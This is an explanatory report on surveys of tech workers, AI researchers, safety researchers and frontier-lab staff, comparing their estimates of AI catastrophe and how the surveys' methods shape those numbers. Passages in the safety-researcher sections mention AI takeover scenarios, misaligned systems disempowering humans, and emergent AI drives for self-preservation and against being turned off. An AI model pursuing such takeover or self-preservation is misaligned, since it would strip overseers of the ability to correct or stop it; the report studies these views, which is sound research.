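How easily people can leave also depends on the job market. When Ipsos MORI did its survey in 2019, 93 percent of UK employers had recently struggled to fill tech jobs, according to a Hays figure cited by Miller and Coldicutt. In 2026 a software company founder told IT Brew that developers were afraid they might not find another job. If he is right, fewer people would leave over the same decision today, even if their views were the same.

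### What memory adds and distorts

Asking workers what they have done has an advantage over asking what they would do, because anyone can say they would quit without giving up a salary. Workers who did quit can also tell researchers what happened next, such as whether the manager gave way or the company replaced them.

But workers who complained or quit over a decision are more likely to remember it than those who did nothing. Those who did nothing may have forgotten the decision by the time of the survey, and so would not be among the 287. That would make the share who left look too high and the share who did nothing look too low.

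Self-justification has a similar effect. A developer who stayed has a reason to conclude that the product wasn't so bad, and one who left partly for better pay may remember leaving mainly on principle. Widder and colleagues also warn that people may give answers that make them look good, and that hindsight can reshape their memories. After a scandal, for example, employees may believe they saw the danger all along. That would raise the 28 percent figure for people who saw a harmful decision, but could lower the share of them who left, because it would add people who did nothing at the time.

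The figure of 5 percent of all tech workers is more reliable than the 18 percent figure because it doesn't depend on how many of the people who stayed remember a harmful decision. It can still be too high, because some people who left exaggerate their ethical motives, or too low, because a survey of tech workers misses anyone who left the industry.

Questions about past behavior also cover only situations people have already faced. Very few tech workers have had to decide whether to build an autonomous weapon, so surveys can only ask the rest what they would do. This is one reason not to compare Doteveryone's 18 percent with the 42 percent of weapons opponents in Zhang's survey who said they would resign or threaten to.

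Individual cases are easier to check than survey answers. Biddle (2026) reported in October, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*, that the research engineer Sofia Liguori had resigned from Google DeepMind over its military contracts. Her name and reasons are public, whereas the people in these surveys were anonymous and none of the researchers report checking their accounts with employers.

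### Polls on Blind

Journalists often use Blind, an app where employees discuss their employers anonymously, to quickly gauge opinion inside a technology company. Users sign up with a work email address, which lets Blind group them by company. Both Blind and its users can post polls. The Post Millennial's *Poll*, for example, reported on a poll about political bias that a Google employee had posted. Any user who sees a poll can choose to vote.

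Blind does not appear to have published a poll about military contracts. The closest is a two-question poll from July 10–17, 2019, which drew 3,826 responses. Slightly more than half of respondents from Microsoft, Google and Amazon were willing to create AI software for law enforcement, compared with 43 percent at IBM and about 37 percent at Apple. Roughly seven in ten worried about misuse of AI. FedScoop's *Many workers at AI companies have reservations about law enforcement use* described the respondents as often willing to build AI for "law enforcement or military use," but the reported question mentioned only law enforcement, and workers willing to build AI for one may not be willing to build it for the other.

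Blind claimed about 115,000 users at Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Even if every response had come from those three companies, only about 3 percent of Blind's users there would have answered. CSET's response rate was about as low, but CSET chose whom to invite, while Blind's respondents chose to join the app and then to answer the poll. People who join an app to complain about work may be unhappier than their colleagues, or more talkative, and no one can tell how this affects the result.

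Some news coverage also misreports the numbers. In August 2018 Blind asked whether Google should offer a censored search engine in China, and 7,369 users answered. MediaPost's *65% Of Google Employees Surveyed Are In 'Favor' Of Censored China Search* listed 42,000 Microsoft employees among the participants, which must be the number of Microsoft employees on Blind.

That poll does show why people find Blind useful. While Google employees were signing a letter protesting the project, 65 percent of the Google users who voted supported it. The result is a good reason to doubt that the signers spoke for everyone, but it doesn't show that most of Google's staff disagreed with them.

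Open web polls are even weaker evidence, because nobody checks where the voters work. After Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms in 2026, HackerNoon ran a poll open to any reader, titled *Did Anthropic make a hero move or a fatal mistake?* It collected 321 votes, 39 percent of them for "hero move."

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) worked with Coventry University to develop a more careful anonymous survey for staff at frontier labs: Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. The questions cover which concerns staff could raise, what stops them from speaking up and how their employer handles complaints. Respondents don't have to name their company. AIWI tries to exclude outsiders by asking about details only an insider would know and by removing contradictory answers. This approach protects staff who wouldn't give a work email address to a survey about whistleblowing,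 but it makes impostors harder to catch than on Blind.

AIWI plans to publish a report on the results. *Call on AI companies* describes earlier interviews with current and former lab insiders, which suggest that many employees don't know, understand or trust their company's internal channels for reporting concerns. If so, some may never complain, and the 93 percent of British AI workers who said in 2019 that their complaints had been resolved would be a poor guide to the labs.

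## How likely AI researchers think a catastrophe is

AI researchers' median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe was 5 percent in 2023, and that is still the figure usually cited. It comes from AI Impacts, a group in Berkeley, California, that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. On policy, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping the development of frontier AI, according to Sandle (2026), *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, a news report of November 7.

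Katja Grace, who leads the AI Impacts surveys, wrote in the group's *FAQ* that she had carried out a fourth one in 2024 and that the results were coming soon, but AI Impacts does not seem to have published them. She gave a similar answer on July 30, 2025 in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*, a forum post by AlexChalk (2025) asking for recent surveys. In November 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reported 241 language models' answers to AI Impacts' extinction question and still compared them with human answers from the 2023 survey.

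The survey by University College London (UCL) seems to show less concern about catastrophe. Only 3.4 percent of AI researchers named existential risk when asked what one thing most worried them about AI. The two survey teams have criticized each other's methods.

### Four versions of the extinction question

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and found email addresses for 92 percent of them. The 2016 and 2022 rounds had covered only NeurIPS and ICML. The 2023 invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. A pilot showed that more people replied when they were paid, so the team offered everyone $50. Fifteen percent of those they reached took part.

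Every round has included a question in which researchers assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, then divide 100 percent among five possible long-run outcomes for humanity. The worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)." In 2016, when AI Impacts invited 1,634 researchers to take part, the median answer for that outcome was 5 percent, and the median for "extremely good" was 20 percent, according to *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020).

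Grace's team later added direct questions about extinction. In 2023, each participant got the older question and one of three versions of the extinction question, chosen at random.

| What researchers estimated | People, 2023 | Median, 2023 | Mean, 2023 | Mean, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 15.7% |
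| Human inability to control AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 20.5% |
| AI advances cause the same outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | not asked |
| The long-run impact is "extremely bad" | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% | 14% |

Thirty-eight percent of researchers gave a probability of at least 10 percent on the "extremely bad" question, and between 41 and 51 percent did on the other three.

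None of these figures is an estimate of extinction alone. The first three questions also cover permanent disempowerment, and Grace acknowledges in the FAQ that nobody knows how respondents divided their estimates between the two. Some respondents wrote comments about outcomes other than extinction. A headline saying researchers see a 5 percent chance of human extinction therefore overstates what the survey found.

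The answers are also inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause a catastrophe, so it can't be more likely than a catastrophe from AI advances in general. Yet researchers asked about losing control gave an average estimate of 19.4 percent, compared with 16.2 percent among those asked the broader question. With samples this large, the difference is unlikely to be due to chance, and the 2022 answers differed in the same direction. Naming a cause probably makes the outcome easier to imagine, which may explain the higher estimates.

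The other inconsistency is between the last row and the rest. The same people gave an average of 9 percent to "extremely bad" outcomes but between 14 and 19 percent to extinction or disempowerment. A few may think that permanent disempowerment would not be extremely bad, but the question format is a more likely explanation. Someone dividing 100 points among five outcomes has to take points from the good ones to raise the worst one, while someone filling in a single blank can raise that number without lowering another.

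Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers came to expect faster progress in AI but not greater danger. In 2022 they saw an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task by 2060. In 2023, after the launch of ChatGPT, they put that date at 2047. Their answers to the two extinction questions asked in both years hardly changed, and the average probability they gave to "extremely bad" outcomes fell.

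### How a median of 5 percent fits a mean of 16

The median is the middle answer when all the answers are in order, and the mean is their sum divided by their number. Suppose ten researchers give these probabilities of catastrophe, in percent:

0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 20, 40, 80

The two middle answers are both 5, so the median is 5 percent. The answers add up to 163, so the mean is 16.3 percent. About half of that total comes from the researcher who said 80. If that researcher had said 30 instead, the mean would drop to 11.3 percent and the median would stay at 5 percent. Four of the ten researchers gave at least 10 percent, roughly the same share as in the real survey.

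The median and the mean each summarize only part of what AI researchers think. The median describes a typical respondent but doesn't show how worried the most worried respondents are. The mean takes those respondents' answers into account but may be close to hardly anyone's answer, as in the example, where nobody gave an answer between 11 and 19.

Answers to the first question in the table varied widely. The middle half spanned 19 percentage points. Since the median was 5 percent, the bottom of that range must be between 0 and 5 percent, and the top between 19 and 24 percent. About a quarter of the researchers therefore put the chance of catastrophe at roughly one in five or higher, while another quarter put it between 0 and 5 percent.

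### What researchers say worries them most

O'Donovan and colleagues, the UCL team, asked AI researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" rather than asking for probabilities. They emailed 99,516 people, picked at random from those who had written AI papers on the preprint site arXiv. Of the 4,260 people whose responses they analyzed, 3,718 answered this question. The team sorted the replies by hand into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each reply.

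Malicious use was the largest category, at 10.6 percent, followed by misuse (9.9 percent), misinformation (8.8 percent) and the impact on jobs (7.1 percent). The 3.4 percent for existential risk amounts to about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that most researchers see AI as a "normal" technology, whose dangers come mainly from how people use it.

The 3.4 percent looks less negligible when compared with the other categories. No worry dominated, and existential risk ranked sixteenth, just behind inequality and ahead of profit-driven development. The figure also depends on how the coders defined their categories. They counted "alignment and control" (4 percent) and "disempowerment" (1 percent) separately, though both overlap with the catastrophe in AI Impacts' questions. Adding these to existential risk gives up to 8.4 percent, or a little less if some replies fell into more than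 one of the three. Some replies about malicious use may also have come from people worried about mass deaths, for example from an engineered virus.

About half of the researchers agreed that artificial general intelligence, which the survey left undefined, is inevitable. Of those who agreed, 5 percent were most worried about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1 percent of the rest. The rest were more likely to name hype as their main worry (10 percent, compared with 2 percent of those who agreed).

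Karanam, a member of the team, gave the result a stronger reading in an article for the public, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, and answered in the headline that "our survey suggests not." But the question allowed only one answer, so a researcher who named fraud as their greatest worry may be almost as worried about extinction.

### Why both results can be true

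The AI Impacts and UCL results can be consistent because the AI Impacts survey asked how likely an event was, while the UCL survey asked what was on respondents' minds. For example, a researcher might think AI has a 5 percent chance of ending in catastrophe, probably decades from now, and be nearly certain that people will use it to spread lies at the next election. Her estimate of catastrophe would match the median in the AI Impacts survey, but her answer in the UCL survey would count toward misinformation.

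AI Impacts found the same pattern within its own survey. It asked 1,345 participants how much concern various AI scenarios deserved over the next 30 years. False information ranked first, with 86 percent saying it deserved substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79 percent. The researchers in the London survey might well have also given a median of 5 percent if they had answered AI Impacts' extinction question.

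Many AI researchers are optimistic about AI but still see serious risks. In the UCL survey, 87 percent of researchers said that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks. In the AI Impacts survey, 68 percent thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of these optimists still put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5 percent or more. In a survey of 2,352 AI scientists by Luye Bao and colleagues, cited by O'Donovan's team, 41 percent saw both high risks and high benefits.

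The two surveys' numbers are also roughly compatible. One in ten of AI Impacts' participants gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 25 percent. If all researchers this pessimistic, and no others, named extinction as their greatest worry, the UCL survey would have found about 10 percent doing so. It found between 3.4 and 8.4 percent, depending on the categories used. Either some very pessimistic researchers worry more about something else, or the UCL sample contained fewer of them.

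Taken literally, a 5 percent chance of everyone dying is worse than almost any amount of fraud or misinformation, so it is odd to give that answer and then name a milder concern. Researchers who do so may discount the distant future, since most versions of the question set no deadline. They may have been thinking of disempowerment rather than extinction. Or they may not have meant the 5 percent very seriously, as critics of the question suspect.

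### Whether the question produces its own answer

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, was one of them, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk" perspective (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). In his view, asking for the probability of extinction promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence.

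O'Donovan and colleagues add that the question treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future and leaves them no way to describe the risk differently. They also note that the organization behind the survey focuses on existential risk. Shendruk makes a related complaint about p(doom) figures in general in *Stop trusting the extinction math* (2026), written after a senior researcher at Anthropic publicly gave a figure above 10 percent. She argues that the number lends scientific authority to a claim without data behind it.

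The best experimental evidence for the critics comes from people outside the AI field. Ezra Karger and colleagues (2023) asked college graduates about existential risks from AI in two ways. Some first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X." Their estimates were lower than the other graduates' by a factor of nearly a million. If AI researchers' answers fell by the same factor, their median of 5 percent would become about 1 in 20 million.

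In the FAQ, Grace replies that someone whose real estimate is one in a million would round it to 0 or 1 percent, not 5. She also knew of only one experiment in which thinking about other rare events lowered people's estimates. If that effect were general, those who had thought most about AI risk should give the lowest estimates, but in her survey their median on the extinction questions was 9 percent, compared with 5 percent among people who had thought about it little.

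This last point is weaker than it seems, because people who worry about a subject tend to think about it more, as Grace and colleagues acknowledge. Their 2024 preprint probably also exaggerates the difference. In one table, 71 percent of researchers who had thought a lot about the subject put more than a 10 percent chance on an extremely bad outcome, compared with 34 percent of those who had thought little about it. But another table gives the first group a median of 5 percent, which is impossible if 71 percent of them were above 10. The first table almost certainly swaps the 71 percent with the 41 percent it lists for extremely *good* outcomes. If so, the correct comparison is 41 percent against 34, which fits the overall figure of 38.

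Grace's most convincing defense of the survey is against the charge that worried people skewed it. Only 10 percent of participants said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. When she counted only those who had thought about it a little or very little, the median estimate of the chance of catastrophe was still 5 percent.

Refusals like Dietterich's probably did not matter much either. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about 10 percent of nonrespondents might have skipped the survey because of their opinions, though she doubts the share was that high. They would make up about 8 percent of everyone the team contacted. Even if all of them had answered zero, and the other nonrespondents resembled the people who took part, the new median would be at about the 45th percentile of the existing answers. Grace reports that this is 5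 percent, the same as the original median.

But the result for people who had barely considered the subject supports the critics in another way. The lowest option on the survey's scale of prior thought was "I can't remember thinking about this." If people near that end of the scale give the same median as everyone else, at least some of them made up the number on the spot, and 5 percent is a convenient answer for anyone who wants to say "unlikely, but I can't rule it out." Grace's evidence shows that the 5 percent doesn't come from a worried minority, but not that respondents held that view before she asked.

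Other objections are weaker. The survey did show disagreement, which O'Donovan's team suggests such surveys hide. Grace and colleagues report that 64 percent of participants gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. Not every participant was asked about extinction first, either, since half answered questions about ordinary dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned it.

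Grace calls the numbers rough estimates that need further analysis. She argues that they are mainly useful for refuting the idea that nobody who works in AI is worried. In the survey, 58 percent of participants gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5 percent chance, which is strong evidence against that idea. But a government can't use the numbers to determine whether the risk is 5 percent or 0.5 percent. A better test would be to repeat Karger's experiment with AI researchers, showing the lightning example to a random half of them.

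### Grace's case against the London survey

Grace judges the UCL survey worse than her own in most relevant ways. Its response rate was 4 percent, compared with 15 percent for hers, and it reported no effort to measure or reduce nonresponse bias. She also says that the process for choosing whom to survey was not transparent, and that the researchers apparently excluded 20 percent of the completed questionnaires.

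She was writing about the team's first report, from 2025. The paper that O'Donovan and colleagues published in March 2026 answers part of this. They list the four arXiv subject areas they searched and say they picked authors at random. They also say they kept only completed questionnaires from people who had consented to take part, which may explain the missing fifth. They put their response rate at 7.6 percent, counting everyone who started the survey. However it is counted, the rate is well below AI Impacts', and the UCL team did not pay respondents. They accept that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to reply.

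The low response rate matters less for this result than for some others. If researchers whose greatest worry is extinction were only half as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would be about 7 percent instead of 3.4, and most researchers would still name another worry. A larger problem is that people use the figure to show how many researchers take extinction seriously. An open question about the single greatest worry can't measure that, however good the sample.

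### Does unfamiliarity explain low concern?

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts to learn why some worry much less about AI risk than others. He emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at NeurIPS, and about 10 percent answered. He asked how well they knew certain AI safety terms and whether they agreed with nine statements. Seventy-seven percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated.

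Many respondents did not know the safety terms. Sixty-three percent had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard of it. This is the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. (The paper's abstract says that only 21 percent had heard of it, but that is the share who knew it at least fairly well.) People who knew the term better were less likely to agree that risks are overstated or that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly." Field concludes that some skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity with safety research than from disagreement with it.

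The link is weak. Familiarity with instrumental convergence and with scalable oversight (supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors) had correlations of −0.18 to −0.30 with the skeptical statements, so it accounts for 3 to 9 percent of the variation in people's answers. Familiarity had no significant relationship with whether people thought researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, the most direct measure of concern on the list.

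Selection could explain most of the negative correlation between knowing the term "instrumental convergence" and agreeing that AI risks are overstated. About ten of the 111 respondents were AI safety researchers, most of whom Field recruited through the AI safety fellowship in which he did the study. Safety researchers know the term from their work, and many chose that work because they were worried about AI. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.57, compared with 3.27 among academics. Given the size of the group, that gap implies a correlation of about −0.4 between being a safety researcher and agreeing with the statement. If being a safety researcher also has a correlation of 0.5 with knowing the term, which seems plausible, these few respondents alone would create a correlation of −0.2 in the whole sample, close to the observed −0.23. The paper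 does not report the correlation without the safety researchers, which would show how much of it remains.

Causation may also run the other way outside that group, since a professor who already finds the danger plausible has more reason to read about it. People can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents were unfamiliar with "instrumental convergence," but 51 percent agreed that drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in sufficiently advanced AI, which is much of what the term refers to.

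Field's survey included an experiment that could have distinguished between the two explanations. He randomly assigned each person one of four short texts, then asked about the statements again. Three of the texts warned about advanced technology, and the fourth was a news article that did not mention existential risk. If ignorance were keeping concern low, the warnings should have increased concern. Opinions moved slightly in that direction, but not enough to rule out chance. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text, so the experiment could reliably detect only a large effect. Five minutes of reading also teaches people little about a field. Both explanations remain possible, though selection needs fewer assumptions.

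Selection can have a far larger effect when people choose to attend an event. Before the discussion began at the Harvard event on AI risk, the audience's average answer to a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' question was 50.5 percent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

### Answers from before 2026

AI Impacts' published answers date from October 2023, UCL's from the summer of 2024, and Field's paper from January 2025. The surveys were all done before the advances of 2026, and some of the opinions they recorded are now out of date. In 2023, researchers thought it would take 27 years for AI to have an even chance of solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, but AI reached that milestone in 2026. In Field's survey, 42 percent agreed that artificial general intelligence was too far away to be worth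 worrying about.

In 2023, researchers' estimates of the likelihood of catastrophe stayed flat while their expectations of progress jumped, so expecting faster progress doesn't necessarily mean they now think catastrophe is more likely. Newer studies cover different questions. For *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 about AI that automates AI research. That sample is too small for meaningful percentages.

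A larger study from late 2025 produced more alarming numbers, but it used a much lower threshold for catastrophe. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 international experts over three rounds. Assuming business as usual, they put the chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 above 10 percent for 18 of 24 risks. Catastrophic outcomes included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses, so an expert could expect a wave of cyberattacks to cause losses that large and still put the chance of extinction at zero.

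The survey that Sandle reported in November 2026 gives the clearest sign that opinion may have shifted. In 2023 Grace's team asked researchers what pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Thirty-five percent chose a slower pace and 38 percent a faster one. In the new survey, more than half wanted to slow or stop frontier development. The questions differ, and a researcher can want to slow the leading companies but be happy with progress elsewhere. The rise from 35 percent to more than half is therefore at best a rough measure of any change.

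## What alignment researchers and frontier lab staff say about the risk

People who work on AI safety think a catastrophe is much more likely than AI researchers overall do, whose median estimate is 5 percent. Three small surveys of safety workers since 2020 found medians between 10 and 30 percent. Nobody appears to have published a survey that samples a frontier lab's workforce, so the public has had to rely on a few interviews and on staff who choose to speak.

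### Three surveys of people who work on AI safety

In August 2020 Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers at organizations that work on AI safety and governance. Their summary, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, reports that 75 people answered, a very high response rate for this kind of survey (56 percent). The median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe due to AI was about 10 percent, and the mean was 23 percent. Astral Codex Ten's *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives medians of about 5 percent for the next 50 years and about 25 percent without a directed effort to prevent a catastrophe.

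In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit known for its pessimism about AI, sent two questions to about 117 people. He asked how likely it was that the future would turn out "drastically less" valuable than it might have been, for each of two reasons:

- humanity does not do enough technical research on AI safety
- AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended

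Forty-four people answered. The median estimate of the risk was 20 percent from too little research and 30 percent from AI systems that don't do what was intended, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. Answers covered almost the whole scale, with one respondent giving about 2 percent for both questions and another giving 98 and 96 percent.

Answers also differed by employer. On the question about AI systems' behavior, the five people who said they worked at MIRI gave a median answer of 70 percent, while those at OpenAI gave a median of 26 percent. Without the five from MIRI, the overall mean would drop from about 40 to about 35 percent. Seventeen people named no employer, and some of them may have worked at MIRI too. Nobody said they worked at DeepMind, although Bensinger had sent the survey there.

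Bensinger's median was three times the one Clarke's team found in 2020. This is surprising because Clarke's team counted catastrophes from war and deliberate misuse, which Bensinger's second question mostly left out, so their estimates should have been higher than his.

The answer format probably explains some of this difference. Clarke's team had respondents choose from a list of probabilities, with fourteen options below 10 percent and only two above 90, which may have made low answers seem normal. Bensinger let respondents write in their own number. His respondents also knew that he worked at MIRI, and about 19 percent of those who named an employer worked there too, compared with 2 percent in the 2020 survey.

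"Drastically less" is also vague. One respondent noted that it could describe either a wonderful future that might have been far better or the destruction of the world, and tried to answer somewhere between the two. Bensinger would have counted a loss of 10 percent of the future's potential value, while the philosopher Toby Ord reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for losing most of it. Bensinger's 30 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of extinction risk, and people who gave the same number may have had different futures in mind.

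The newest survey, from February 2026, was worded more clearly. The organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, an invitation-only meeting, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100." Among the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25 percent and the mean was 34 percent. The middle half of the answers ran from 14 to 50 percent, and nine people said 70 percent or more.

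That question did not mention AI. Most attendees presumably had AI in mind, but one wrote that most of their estimate came from the indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization. Another put extinction below 10 percent and thought disempowerment much more likely. The 25 percent figure is therefore not an estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone, because it also covers other causes and outcomes short of extinction.

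### Agreement on danger, disagreement on how it happens

Safety researchers who give similar probabilities of an AI catastrophe often expect different kinds of catastrophe. Clarke's team asked respondents to suppose that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to divide the probability among five scenarios and an "other" category. In one scenario, a single hostile system quickly takes over the world. In two others, many AI systems pursue goals that people did not intend, and humans lose some or all of their influence over the future. The last two are war and deliberate misuse.

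The five scenarios had similar median probabilities, all between 10 and 12.5 percent, while "other" had a median of 20 percent. But for every scenario, at least one respondent gave a probability of 70 percent or more. The median respondent gave the three scenarios about misaligned AI a combined 50 percent. Respondents had little confidence in their answers, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

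Seventy-three percent of the 2026 attendees wanted their field to spend more effort on preventing humans from using AI to seize power, for example to set up a permanent authoritarian state. On average, attendees leaned slightly toward spending less effort on preventing AI itself from taking over. The question was about where extra effort should go, and AI takeover already gets a lot of effort, so this result doesn't show that they thought a takeover unlikely.

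### How much selection could explain

Safety researchers' high estimates are partly a result of who joins the field, as Astral Codex Ten pointed out about the 2020 survey.

The 2023 AI Impacts survey gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. Half of the AI researchers who answered its main extinction question gave 5 percent or more. If only this more worried half could become safety researchers, and nobody changed their mind afterward, the new group's median would be the original group's 75th percentile, which was between 19 and 24 percent. The new group's mean would be between 27 and 32 percent, because the overall mean was 16.2 percent and the less worried half must have averaged between 0 and 5 percent.

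These figures are close to the 25 and 34 percent from the 2026 summit. Even fairly mild selection could therefore account for most of the gap between safety researchers and everyone else, even if nobody learned anything from the work. The calculation doesn't prove that selection caused the gap, and the two surveys asked different questions. Safety researchers also make up far less than half of the field, so if they were simply its most worried members, their estimates would be much higher.

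In the 2020 survey, 69 percent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the scenario of a single hostile system since their first year in the field. Clarke's team cautions that some may have done so only because they came to think another kind of catastrophe would happen first.

Field's survey, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, suggests which beliefs separate safety researchers from their colleagues. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers averaged 1.29 for the statement that "we can always just turn off our AIs if they behave badly," compared with 2.93 for academics. They were also more inclined to think that existing methods can produce artificial general intelligence (3.57 against 2.40). The groups were much closer on whether advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control (3.71 against 3.35). The sample included only about ten safety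 researchers, so these averages are imprecise, but they suggest that the groups disagree less about whether AI could behave badly than about how soon that could matter and whether people could stop it.

### The missing survey of lab staff

The largest gap in the evidence on what AI workers think about catastrophe is that no frontier lab appears to have published a survey of its staff on existential risk. A lab has a complete list of its employees and could survey them in a week. The AI Whistleblower Initiative's anonymous survey is about raising concerns rather than estimating risk. Open letters, such as the one that more than 1,300 lab employees signed in July 2026, can't fill the gap because they don't count the people who disagree.

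The surveys of safety researchers include a few lab employees, such as the OpenAI staff who answered Bensinger's survey. But those staff worked on long-term questions about AI, and the survey told other staff not to reply. Labs also employ engineers, salespeople, lawyers and recruiters, whose views may be quite different. Their views can't be inferred from those of industry engineers elsewhere either. In Field's survey, industry respondents agreed slightly more than academics did that catastrophic risks are overstated.

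The closest thing to a sample of lab researchers is 25 interviews that Field and colleagues did in 2025, after inviting 182 people. Seven of the interviewees worked at a frontier lab and four had left one. Ten of the 25 were recruited through professional contacts or earlier participants' recommendations, a method that tends to select people who know one another.

Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The interviewers did not ask for a probability of extinction, so the result can't be compared with the survey medians. Every participant from a frontier lab said they regularly discussed self-improving AI at work and that their company encouraged these conversations. Academics had often given the idea little thought, and one PhD student said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being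 a bit of a crackpot."

Not all lab researchers agreed. One expected the change to be gradual and visible, and objected to the idea that somebody would one day simply get self-improvement working.

### The Gladstone interviews

An older set of probability estimates from lab staff, still in circulation, comes from Gladstone AI, a small company that wrote a report on AI and national security for the US State Department. In *Defense in Depth*, Harris, Harris and Beall (2024) say they drew on conversations with more than 200 people over 13 months, including government officials, computing experts and "formal and informal contacts" at the frontier labs. This group was not a sample of lab staff, and Gladstone says it asked only a handful of researchers for probabilities, in December 2023.

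The answers ranged from 4 to 20 percent. According to a CNN story carried by ABC 17 News, the question was about the chance that an AI incident could lead to "global and irreversible effects" in 2024. These figures look very high for a single year. If the chance of extinction were 4 percent every year, the chance over ten years would be about 34 percent (1 − 0.96¹⁰). At 20 percent a year, it would be about 89 percent.

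But the researchers were almost certainly estimating something broader than extinction, since Harris and colleagues define catastrophic risks as events "up to and including" those that would lead to human extinction. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who is very worried about AI, wrote in *On the Gladstone Report* that figures this high would make no sense as the existential risk for 2024 alone. He found the low end reasonable if a catastrophe meant something like 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage.

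Gladstone also described the question as the chance of ending up, during 2024, "on a path to" a catastrophic outcome. A researcher could expect the path to begin that year and the disaster to come much later, which makes the estimates nearly impossible to check. No global catastrophe occurred in 2024, but someone who answered 20 percent could still say that the world unknowingly started on such a path that year.

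The people who spoke to Gladstone were probably more worried than their colleagues. Jeremie Harris, who co-wrote the report, told TIME that the project had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their organizations would avoid a catastrophe. The interviews are good evidence that some people inside the labs had these doubts in 2023, but they don't show how many.

### What named staff said in September 2026

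Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in early September 2026 after three years of research into training AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In a post on X explaining his resignation, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade," and that many executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than to the press (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*).

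Two colleagues who still worked at Anthropic backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, agreed that staff really do believe AI could kill all humans, and estimated the chance at ">10% within the next decade." Samuel Marks, who leads research on overseeing AI systems, wrote that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly in the next few years. He added that senior employees tend to be more concerned. Marks was speaking for himself, not for Anthropic (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*).

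*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as predicting a 10 to 25 percent chance that something goes "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization." In 2025 he told Axios there was a 25 percent chance that things go "really, really badly," according to its later article *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*.

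| Who | Outcome | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab researchers polled by Gladstone | "Global and irreversible effects" | 2024 | 4–20% |
| Amodei, earlier range | Catastrophe on the scale of civilization | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Amodei, 2025 | Things go "really, really badly" | Not stated | 25% |
| Coxon, 2026 | AI kills everyone | By the end of the decade | None |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | Next ten years | More than 10% |
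| Marks, 2026 | Extinction or similarly bad outcomes | Possibly the next few years | None |

Although these numbers look similar, they are probabilities of different events, so averaging them to report that insiders put the risk at about 15 or 20 percent would not give the probability of anything. Suppose one researcher thinks there is a 12 percent chance that AI kills everyone within ten years, a 20 percent chance that it ever does, a 25 percent chance of some disaster on the scale of civilization, and a 35 percent chance that the future turns out drastically worse than it could have been. These estimates are consistent, because each event includes the one before it, but their average, 23 percent, isn't the researcher's estimate for any of the four events.

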